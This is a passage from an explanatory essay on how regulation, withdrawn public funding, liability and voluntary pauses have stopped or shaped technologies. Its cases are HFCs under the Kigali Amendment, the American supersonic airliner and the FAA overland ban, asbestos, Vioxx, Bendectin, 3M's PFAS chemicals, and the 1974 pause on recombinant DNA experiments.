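Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family of substitutes that includes HFC-134a, contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone the way CFCs do, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 world consumption of HFCs was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mainly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. That October governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% in stages, the last of them in 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified it, that world production peaked in 2023, and that the cuts are expected to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. A substitute that solves one problem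 can thus cause another, and governments did not agree to control HFCs until almost three decades after the original treaty.

The treaty also did not stop every rival producer. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was evidently making it illegally. Detecting such production depends on measuring the air, and large regions still have few monitoring stations. At the November 2026 meeting, governments failed to agree on how to run new stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

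Even so, countries have phased out about 99.5% of the chemicals the treaty was meant to eliminate. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

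The ozone hole varies a lot from year to year because of the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds. One scientist who tracks the hole estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of these chemicals as in 2000.

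The ozone layer may recover later than the 2022 assessment projected, because the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Governments had assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that this use would decline. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that found this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals escape. At that rate, the leaks would delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

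## Regulation and public money: the American supersonic airliner

DuPont gave up CFCs partly because it anticipated regulation. The American supersonic airliner ended when Congress stopped funding its development in March 1971 and Boeing would not continue with its own money. No rule prohibited the aircraft at the time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States two years later. That ban is still in force, though the FAA now proposes to replace it.

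### Four forms of regulation

"Regulation" can mean at least four things, each of which affects a firm's choice differently: approval before sale, a ban or limit, a credible threat of either, and a refusal of public money.

A firm that needs official approval before it can sell a product, such as a new drug or a new type of aircraft, earns nothing from it until then, so the firm has to supply the evidence and bear the cost of every delay. Abandoning the product is easier at this stage than after launch, because the firm gives up only the sales it hopes for.

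A ban or limit takes the decision away from the firm and also binds its rivals, at least within the country. What the rule forbids matters a lot, because a limit on noise gives a manufacturer a reason to build something quieter, but a ban on the activity that makes the noise does not.

A firm facing a threatened rule can still choose whether to give up the technology, but it runs a greater risk of a costly forced exit later. The prospect of CFC rules put DuPont in this position. The threat has little effect on managers who expect the next government to drop the rule.

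A government's refusal to fund a project changes what a firm does only if private investors won't pay instead. Suppose an aircraft would cost $1 billion to develop, and its maker expects to earn $400 million from selling it. If the government pays 90% of the development cost, the maker spends $100 million to earn $400 million and goes ahead. If the government pays nothing, the maker would lose $600 million, so it stops. A firm that expected to earn $2 billion would go ahead either way.

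### An airliner on public money

President John F. Kennedy announced the American supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963, about six months after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. The government would pay 75% of the development cost and the manufacturers the rest. The manufacturers thought their share was too large, and by the time Boeing was working on prototypes, the government was paying 90%.

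Boeing had beaten Lockheed to the contract at the end of 1966 with a design for an aircraft that would carry 250 to 300 passengers and cruise at nearly three times the speed of sound. The wings were meant to swing backwards for fast flight, but the mechanism was too heavy, and in 1968 Boeing changed to fixed wings. The government planned to collect a royalty on each aircraft and would recover its money after about 300 sales.

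The airlines' 122 orders made that look possible, but they reserved places in the production queue and did not commit the airlines to buy. In January 1970 Boeing's own 747 entered service, with far more seats and a much lower cost per passenger.

The sonic boom made the sales problem worse. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, sudden jumps in air pressure that people on the ground hear as a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for the whole supersonic part of the flight, over a strip of land tens of miles wide. In the late 1960s government forecasters expected sales of roughly 1,200 aircraft if airlines could fly them supersonically over land, and roughly 500 if they could not.

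### Six months of booms over Oklahoma City

The FAA had tried to find out how much of this noise people would tolerate. From February to July 1964, military jets made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day and only in daytime. The planners aimed for a pressure of 1 to 2 pounds per square foot (psf) at ground level.

The city had reason to tolerate the booms. Its economy depended heavily on an FAA centre and an Air Force base, and its chamber of commerce held a dinner to celebrate when the FAA chose it. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed nearly 3,000 adults three times to see whether they would get used to the booms. Instead, people grew less tolerant. The share who said they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from about 90% in the first round to 73% in the last.

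The final report emphasised the "overwhelming majority" who could live with the booms. But an airline network covering the country would have exposed many millions of people, so the 27% who could not were a serious obstacle. The tests also included no booms at night, and residents may have been more patient because they knew the flights would end. Thousands of them filed claims for cracked plaster, broken windows and other damage. The FAA rejected most of the claims, which hurt its cause.

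### The campaign and the votes

In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned through newspaper advertisements and a handbook on the SST. The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and other groups formed a coalition against the aircraft in 1970. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had reviewed the project for President Nixon, told Congress that year that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets.

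Other opponents cared more about the money. William Proxmire, a Democrat known for attacking wasteful spending, led the opposition in the Senate. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy.

The warning about skin cancer came late, on 2 March 1971, when James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House subcommittee that water vapour from a large SST fleet would thin the ozone layer. He estimated this would cause 5,000 to 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Supporters of the aircraft ridiculed him for his interest in UFOs.

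| Date | Chamber | Against funding | For funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 52 | 41 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 215 | 204 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 51 | 46 |
| 12 May 1971 | House | 197 | 201 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 58 | 37 |

After the Senate's vote in December 1970, Congress agreed to pay for the project only until the end of March. The two votes in March ended it. In May the House tried to revive it, but Boeing's chairman, William Allen, said restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused by a wide margin.

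### What Congress knew about ozone

The strongest scientific case that the SST would damage the ozone layer came after Congress voted in March. It concerned nitrogen oxides, gases that form in hot engines. The Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 how these gases destroy ozone in nature. Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, took up the question of aircraft exhaust at a scientific meeting that opened on the day of the House vote. In August 1971 he published a calculation in *Science* that the exhaust from 500 SSTs could reduce the ozone layer by about half.

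The Department of Transportation then ran a three-year study, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP), which reported around the end of 1974. It concluded that the few Concordes and Soviet supersonic airliners planned at the time would have effects too small to detect, but that a large fleet would need engines with much lower emissions. The summary stressed the small fleet, and some newspapers took this to mean that the scare had been baseless. Johnston and others protested, because the body of the report implied that 500 aircraft like Boeing's would destroy more than 10% of the ozone.

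By the end of the 1970s, new laboratory measurements of the reactions had cut the predicted ozone loss to almost nothing, and later work raised it again. McDonald had identified a real question, but he blamed the wrong gas and was more confident than the evidence in 1971 justified.

### Safety or cost

Three senators or six House members changing sides would have reversed the March vote in their chamber. Any argument that swayed a few members could therefore have been decisive, and several probably were.

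The skin cancer warning is the easiest to discount. The Senate had already voted against the SST in December, before McDonald testified, and by a wider margin than it did afterward. The warning could have mattered more in the House, which had supported the project in 1970. But the House had also just begun to record how each member voted on amendments, so members could no longer back an unpopular subsidy anonymously.

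Noise is harder to separate from cost, because the sonic boom was one of the main reasons the aircraft made commercial sense only with a subsidy. Losing the overland routes because of the boom removed more than half of the forecast sales. With a smaller market, Boeing needed public money, which gave opponents an annual vote in Congress that they could win. If the SST had promised a large enough profit, Boeing could have raised the money without Congress.

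Cost and weak demand were therefore probably decisive, as was the sonic boom, mainly because it reduced demand. Even a silent SST might have failed, since it would still have burned far more fuel per passenger than a 747.

### Concorde, where the money continued

Britain and France kept paying for Concorde. Their 1962 treaty had no clause allowing either country to leave, and when a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue. The cost rose from an early estimate of less than £200 million to more than £1 billion.

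Airlines once held about 70 options to buy Concorde. Pan American and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its overland ban, and other airlines followed. Airlines had expected the ban since the FAA proposed it in 1970, but it can't have been the whole reason. Concorde also carried only about 100 passengers and used a lot of fuel, which became much more expensive after the oil crisis that autumn.

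Only the national airlines of Britain and France bought Concorde. Flying Magazine's *Supersonic Flight's New Golden Age Getting Closer* (2026) reports that the 14 airliners in service carried more than 2.5 million passengers before Concorde retired in 2003. The overland ban largely confined its American services to routes across the Atlantic. The American airline Braniff offered Concorde flights between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, but it had to fly them slower than sound and soon gave them up.

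Concorde supports the opponents' view that the American government would have lost its money. The comparison is imperfect because Boeing's aircraft would have carried more than twice as many people, but Concorde shows that public money can keep an aircraft flying for decades without creating a market for it.

### Replacing the overland ban

In 1973 researchers could not say what level of sonic boom was acceptable, so the FAA restricted speed rather than boom level. It banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special permission. The FAA's proposal to replace the ban, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), says that the agency's aim was to protect people from booms, and that it already thought supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might become possible.

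On 10 February 2025, Boom Supersonic, a private American company, demonstrated such a flight with its XB-1 test aircraft. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. If a pilot flies high up and only slightly faster than sound, the shock waves bend upwards as they descend into warmer air and do not reach the ground. People below may hear a low rumble, which NASA has compared to background street noise. An aircraft flying this way saves much less time than it would at Concorde's speed, and the technique works only in suitable weather.

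Four months later, in *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The FAA took more than a year to propose a replacement. Its proposal of 30 June 2026 would let an operator fly supersonically without special permission if the boom's pressure at ground level stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot and the FAA accepted the operator's method of ensuring this. The weakest booms planned for Oklahoma City were about nine times as strong.

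DLA Piper's *FAA adopts Air Force categorical exclusion for high-altitude supersonic flight testing* (2026) reports that the comment period closed on 17 August with 488 comments posted and the old ban still in force. The FAA plans to complete the rule in mid-2027, according to *FAA拟解禁超音速客机* (NASA爱好者, 2026), an article from a Chinese spaceflight blog. The article also describes an objection from Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. He argues that pressure doesn't reflect how much a boom annoys people, and points out that a United Nations expert panel dropped it as a measure in 2014.

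Congress may write the change into law. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights as long as no boom reaches the ground, AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight* reports. A Senate committee approved the measure in July, according to the Office of Congressman Troy Nehls' *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce* (2026).

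Neither change would be enough to put a supersonic airliner into service. The FAA must also set noise limits for take-off and landing before it can certify one, and in June 2026 it promised to propose them later that year (FAA, 2026). Boom has not yet built its planned airliner, Overture. According to AIN's *Boom Supersonic Makes NBAA-BACE Debut* (2025), the company hoped to show a prototype in 2026, fly it in 2027 and win certification by the end of the decade. It has meanwhile gone into business supplying power equipment for AI data centres. Hermeus, another private company, received permission in April 2026 for up to seven supersonic test flights of an unmanned aircraft over a military range in New Mexico.

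NASA is working on a different solution, an experimental plane called the X-59 whose shape is meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground hear a quiet thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (NASA 2026) and had made 25 flights by 21 August. Those flights could not be used to judge how quiet it was, because a chase plane accompanied it each time and, according to NASA, that plane's booms masked the sound. NASA planned to start measuring the thump later in the year and then ask people on the ground what they thought of it.

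The FAA's proposal would still bar an aircraft like the X-59 from flying supersonically over land if its thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot. The agency wants more research first and does not expect an international standard for quiet booms until 2031.

### Why the ban lasted

For most of the ban's 53 years, hardly anyone had an aircraft that needed it lifted. Boeing had stopped work on its supersonic airliner, Concorde's airlines had settled for ocean routes, and a NASA programme in the 1990s to develop technology for a new supersonic airliner ended without producing one. Because the rule limited speed rather than noise, a company that made a quieter supersonic aircraft would still have had to persuade the FAA to change the rule before it could sell many.

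New technology was necessary for regulators to reconsider the ban, but the timing owes more to politics. NASA had measured Mach cutoff flights before Boom made its own, and the FAA had foreseen boomless flight in 1973. By 2025, a company also expected to profit from a change, and a president wanted to remove the rule. The evidence of harm had not weakened. The FAA says the concerns behind the original ban "remain true today" and proposes to allow only flights that avoid the boom. A restriction is much harder to reconsider if no version of the product can avoid the harm.

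The refusal of money in 1971 was harder to reverse than it looked. Congress could have restored the funds in any later budget, but Boeing began at once to break up its team and cancel its contracts, so restarting became expensive within two months. The refusal also stopped the project only because it depended on the government. Boom relies mainly on private investors, so Congress could not end Overture by withholding a subsidy, but the overland ban still limits where airlines could fly it.

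## Liability: asbestos, Vioxx, Bendectin and 3M's fluorochemicals

Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner before it flew. Courts usually act much later, because victims can rarely claim damages until the harm has happened. Liability therefore prevents harm only if a firm foresees the lawsuits.

### How liability should deter

Suppose a product earns its maker $10 million a year and does $15 million of damage to other people. If the maker pays nothing for the damage, it keeps selling. If courts make it pay in full, it loses $5 million a year, so it stops, or makes the product safer if that costs less. The firm, which usually knows the product best, works out which option is better, so no official has to.

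For liability to work, victims must be able to show whose product hurt them, which is easier with a prescription drug than with asbestos dust from a dozen suppliers. Damages must also come due soon enough to matter to the managers making the decision. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, writes that liability can fail because a firm may never be sued or may be unable to pay.

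A firm that cannot pay everything it owes is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because they can lose only what they have.

In this invented example, two firms each run a plant with a 5% chance of an accident that would cause $1 billion in harm. A $20 million safety system would remove the risk.

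| Firm's assets | Most it can lose | Expected loss without the system | Does it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $100 million | $100 million | $5 million | No |

The expected harm is $50 million either way, but the smaller firm ignores nine-tenths of it, so it may build a plant that a richer firm would consider too risky.

Insurance could close the gap, but the smaller firm has little reason to buy it, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover damages the firm could never have paid. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if the insurer can check how careful the firm is and set the premium to match. Shavell shows that compulsory cover may make matters worse if the insurer can't do this, because a fully insured firm no longer risks even its own assets.

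### What the asbestos makers knew

Asbestos is a cheap, fireproof mineral fibre that manufacturers put into insulation, roofing and brake linings. Its dust lodges in the lungs and can cause asbestosis (scarring that makes breathing difficult), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Johns-Manville was the largest American supplier for decades.

American and Canadian insurers were among the first to react. Soon after 1918, they began refusing to insure asbestos workers, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. Manville later admitted in court that it had known by the early 1930s of the link between asbestosis and heavy exposure in mines, mills and factories. The evidence on cancer took longer to emerge. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the causes of cancer, traces that evidence from a single case in 1935 to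 a 1955 study in which heavily exposed factory workers had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate.

Manville's executives tried to keep the dangers of asbestos quiet. In 1935 the company's chief lawyer, Vandiver Brown, wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of a rival producer, that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) describes how the two companies led an industry group that paid a laboratory for research on condition that the funders would decide whether to publish it. Manville put no health warnings on its asbestos products until 1964, when Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, published research that made the danger to insulation workers hard to dispute.

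However, the makers were not hiding settled science. In *Manville*, an essay on the company's bankruptcy, Epstein (1982) points out that, according to a 1938 government study, new cases of asbestosis would probably stop if factories kept dust below a certain level. A survey of naval shipyards published in 1946 concluded that covering pipes with asbestos was not a dangerous occupation. But 95% of the men surveyed had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer than that to show, which made the product look safe.

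### Damages forty years late

Disease typically appears 20 to 40 years after a worker first breathes asbestos, according to *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a RAND study. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 40 years is worth 14 cents today, so the delay alone removes most of liability's deterrent effect, as it did for DuPont. The managers who made the decision will also have retired by then.

Epstein argues that until the 1960s asbestos suppliers faced "no discernible risk of tort liability", that is, of being sued for damages by people they had injured. Workers' compensation covered a supplier's own employees, but it paid limited sums and generally barred them from suing. Manville's records weaken this argument a little. Its directors were authorising settlements with former employees in 1933, and the industry commissioned research partly to fight such claims. But Epstein is probably right that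 nobody foresaw the suits that ruined Manville. Most of those came from people who worked for its customers.

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969, and recalled blowing dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. The jury set the damages at $79,436, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973 in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, in an opinion by Judge Wisdom.

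American asbestos use peaked that same year and then fell steeply. Borel's case can't explain the whole decline, because federal limits on workplace dust had begun in 1972 and Selikoff's findings were well known by then. At Manville, though, Calhoun and Hiller write that asbestos remained a major ingredient in most of the company's main products until well after the lawsuits began, and declined rapidly only in the mid-1980s.

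Manville's insurers refused to renew its cover in 1976, saying they could not estimate future claims. The next year a lawyer for the victims discovered the letters between Brown and Simpson, and new suits rose from 159 in 1976 to 792 in 1978. In 1981 juries first ordered the company to pay punitive damages, which firms generally cannot insure against.

By August 1982 Manville was defending about 16,500 claims and receiving 500 more each month. Epstein put the cost of all present and future claims at over $2 billion, about twice the company's net worth. Manville filed for bankruptcy that month although its business was still profitable.

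Shareholders lost most of the company to a trust for the victims under the court's plan, approved in 1986. But they could lose no more than the company was worth, and many had presumably bought their shares long after the harmful sales. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, notes that payments to claimants did not resume until 1995, thirteen years after the filing.

RAND counted about 730,000 asbestos claimants and at least 8,400 defendants by the end of 2002. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which about $30 billion reached victims after legal costs. At least 73 companies facing asbestos claims had gone bankrupt by mid-2004, and lawyers turned to companies with a much smaller part in the harm. RAND warns that executives have no reason to change their behaviour if they think verdicts have little to do with it.

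### Vioxx: ahead of the lawsuits, behind the evidence

Merck faced a much shorter delay. Its painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. But about 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

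Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. The trial could not rule this out because no patients took a placebo, but naproxen would have had to be remarkably protective to explain the whole gap. The FDA had the results added to the drug's label in 2002. Merck kept selling Vioxx and never ran a large trial designed to measure the risk to the heart.

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. It compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 patients. In September 2004 the trial's safety monitors advised stopping it. In the published results, 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, about a week after it learned of the problem.

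Vioxx had sales of $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11% of Merck's total. Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the withdrawal, which reduced its market value by about $27 billion. That is more than ten years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate, so investors must have feared more than the lost sales. They probably expected lawsuits, though they may also have thought less of Merck's other drugs.

Some patients had sued before the withdrawal, but tens of thousands sued afterwards. The first jury, in Texas in August 2005, awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx, but an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Merck fought the cases one at a time and won most of the trials. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest, slightly less than two years of Vioxx sales.

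Merck almost certainly could have kept selling Vioxx for a while. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said at the time that a new warning label might have been enough, and in February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 to let the drug return. The APPROVe results determined when Merck withdrew it, but the role of liability is harder to establish. Withdrawal could not cancel claims over past sales, and it gave people who had taken Vioxx a reason to sue. But if Merck had kept selling the drug, any heart attack in a user after September 2004 would have been far easier to blame on the company, because it could no longer argue that naproxen explained the excess heart attacks.

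Merck withdrew Vioxx four years after VIGOR, sooner than the median of six years that Onakpoya and colleagues found for withdrawn drugs. It also stopped earlier than Manville did, but late given the evidence. In *The Lancet* in 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the trials in the order they finished and concluded that the extra heart attacks were clear by the end of 2000. Merck disputed this, and its own pooled analysis had found no excess compared with placebo. The evidence in 2000, even if ambiguous, was a strong reason to run the missing trial. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States while it was on sale.

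### Bendectin: a safe drug that lawsuits ended

Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, also made Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy. It went on sale in 1956, and the ingredients it kept throughout were the antihistamine doxylamine and vitamin B6. More than 30 million women took it.

At the 1.5% rate of abnormalities that McBride gave for all babies, 30 million pregnancies would produce 450,000 affected children even if Bendectin caused none of the abnormalities. Their parents knew about thalidomide, so a pill taken in early pregnancy was an obvious thing to blame. Families began suing in 1977.

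The studies did not support the claim that Bendectin caused birth defects. In 1980 an FDA advisory panel found no demonstrated link. In 1994 Paul McKeigue and colleagues combined 27 studies and found that birth defects were 0.95 times as common among babies exposed to the drug as among others, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 1.04. Bendectin might conceivably have caused a rare defect that the studies were too small to detect, but not harm on the scale of thalidomide's.

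Merrell stopped making Bendectin in June 1983, shortly after a jury in Washington awarded one family $750,000. Insurance for the drug reportedly cost $10 million a year, when annual sales were about $13 million. The next year the company offered $120 million, more than nine times those annual sales, to settle all the claims, but an appeals court blocked the settlement. In 1985 a jury hearing more than 1,100 claims together decided that Bendectin had not caused the birth defects. Merrell also got the Washington verdict overturned, more than a decade after the award.

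One of the later suits, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, reached the Supreme Court in 1993. The Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are scientifically sound before letting a jury hear the testimony. This rule might have kept Bendectin on the market if it had come ten years earlier.

Birth defects did not become rarer after Bendectin left the market, but more pregnant women went to hospital with severe vomiting. Duchesnay kept selling the same combination of ingredients in Canada, and the FDA approved it in 2013 as Diclegis. The evidence that it is safe is stronger than the evidence that it helps much. Researchers who reanalysed the main trial in 2018 doubted that most patients would notice the benefit.

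### 3M's two exits

3M left the fluorochemical business in two stages, 22 years apart. In May 2000 it said it would phase out PFOS, the chemical behind its Scotchgard fabric protector, along with related products, including the PFOA it supplied to DuPont. These chemicals belong to the PFAS family, often called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. 3M's tests had found PFOS in the blood of people across the United States who had no connection with its factories.

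The products earned about $320 million a year, roughly 2% of 3M's sales. The company described the exit as responsible management and said the chemicals posed no known health risk. But it made the announcement after talks with the EPA, whose officials said they would otherwise have moved to take PFOS off the market. Few people outside 3M knew enough to sue at that point, so the deciding factors were probably the threat of regulation and 3M's own data, without which the EPA would have had little to act on. 3M also soon had a substitute, a new version of Scotchgard based on a related chemical that leaves the body faster.

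In December 2022 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025 and work to stop using them in its products. It was giving up about $1.3 billion in annual sales, some 4% of its total. This time 3M faced lawsuits as well as regulators. It had paid Minnesota $850 million in 2018 to settle a pollution case, and thousands of water suppliers and individuals were suing. Neither pressure was clearly decisive, because both were growing and the business was small compared with either.

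3M's settlements have since grown much larger. Boone (2026), in *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'*, lists more than $10 billion for public water systems and $450 million for New Jersey. In November 2026, 3M agreed to pay up to another $7.35 billion to as many as 120,000 people who say contaminated groundwater made them ill. It admits no liability and can cancel the deal if too few of them accept. With the Minnesota payment, the total comes to over $18 billion, about fourteen times the annual sales that 3M gave up in 2022.

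Most of that money is for pollution that had already happened by 2022, so 3M could not have avoided paying it by leaving the business that year. It could have avoided much of it by leaving in the 1970s, when the payments were still half a century away. Even the latest settlement will be paid slowly, with $50 million due in 2026 and nothing in 2027, according to Reuters' *3M commits US$7.35 billion to settle 'forever chemicals'-related claims* (2026).

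Unlike Manville, 3M can afford to pay. 3M's *Form 10-K* (2026) values the shares held by outside investors at about $80.7 billion.

3M has kept the first of its 2022 promises but not fully achieved the second. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reports that the company ended its own PFAS production on time but still expects to use PFAS from other suppliers in some products. The campaign group ChemSec counts thousands of such products in *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026).

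In theory, it makes sense to use both liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argues that regulators know too little about the risks to set perfect rules, while firms discount lawsuits that may never come or that they could not pay for. Liability and regulation can each make up for some of what the other misses.

### Blame rather than danger

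Under the rule Judge Wisdom applied in Borel's case, a seller has to warn only of dangers it knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. New Jersey's highest court was stricter in July 1982, a month before Manville's bankruptcy, when it barred asbestos companies from arguing that nobody could have known of the hazard when they made the products, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982).

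The Supreme Court of California ruled the opposite way by six votes to one, allowing manufacturers to argue that nobody could have known of the danger. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" asked Justice Edward Panelli, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield* (1991). The court reasoned that without this defence a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product.

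Proof that a company knew of a harm also increases the damages it pays. Borel's family won using published research, four years before the Simpson letters surfaced, so the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes too far in saying that asbestos suits succeeded only after lawyers obtained documents showing that producers knew of the harm. But the letters made later cases much more expensive. Justice Clifford's opinion in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986) upheld a jury award of $91,000 in compensation to a sick worker and his wife, plus $240,000 in punitive damages against Manville.

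Bendectin seems to contradict this, because Merrell gave it up over harm the drug had not caused. The company could not afford the risk that some juries would blame the drug anyway, or the cost of persuading the others. Liability depends on what lawyers can prove, or might persuade a jury to believe, which can differ greatly from how dangerous the product is.

A firm can therefore reduce its liability by leaving less proof, as DuPont tried to do with PFOA. Calhoun and Hiller argue that the threat of lawsuits encourages managers to withhold information victims need about hazards. Judge Wisdom held that manufacturers must test their products and keep up with the science, so that they could not plead ignorance. But a court can enforce that duty only after someone sues. In the 33 years that Borel worked with asbestos, none of the manufacturers tested how their insulation affected the men who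 installed it.

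## Voluntary pauses: recombinant DNA and leaded petrol

People can agree to stop using a technology while they find out whether it is dangerous, whereas a lawsuit for damages has to wait until somebody is hurt. American biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in this way in 1974. Half a century earlier, the company that sold the lead additive for petrol had suspended sales while scientists studied whether the additive was poisoning the public. Both pauses ended when experts said it was safe enough to go on. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the resumed experiments, but lead from petrol went on harming children for decades.

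### What a voluntary pause needs

A pause is voluntary if the people who stop could legally carry on. It needs a stated scope, so that everyone can tell which work would break it. It also needs a condition for ending, because people may only agree to stop for a limited time. Someone has to judge whether that condition is met, preferably someone who gains nothing from a restart.

There must also be few enough participants for them to notice a breach. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 1% chance of breaking a pause in a given year. The chance that all of them comply that year is about 90% with 10 laboratories and under 1% with 500. A large group is also harder to watch, and a laboratory that merely suspects a rival of cheating may start work again.

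### Cutting and joining DNA

Bacteria often carry small rings of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. Scientists can open a plasmid with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever it meets a particular short sequence. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves a loose strand at each cut that sticks to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever species it came from. Another enzyme seals the join. Scientists then put the altered plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

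Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that by October 1973, John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put frog DNA into bacteria this way. The bacteria copied the DNA and began to transcribe it into RNA. If bacteria could also make the protein an animal gene codes for, a vat of them might produce human insulin.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests may have been the best-understood species in the world. But it also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

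Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was the first to stop. His laboratory planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971 and that her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm. SV40 had already contaminated some polio vaccines, and nobody could yet rule out that it caused cancer in people. That autumn Berg postponed putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*.

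Other scientists became worried in June 1973, when Boyer told a conference how easily EcoRI joined DNA from different sources. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work. He met with six colleagues in April 1974, one of whom, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

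### What the letter asked

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to hold off on two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. Scientists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, but Berg and colleagues urged them to think carefully first.

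Berg later objected to the word "moratorium" for this reason. In an interview with the DNA Learning Center, *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, he said that not every conceivable experiment was dangerous and that the letter had not asked for a general halt.

The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". That condition was vague, but the letter's eleven signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a rough date for reviewing the pause and a group to do it. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to test the risks and write guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

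Time's *DOOMSDAY* found no such attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. It helped that the biologists were a small group. According to Michigan Public (2025), some of the field's top researchers called for the pause and then brought the key players together to decide what to do.

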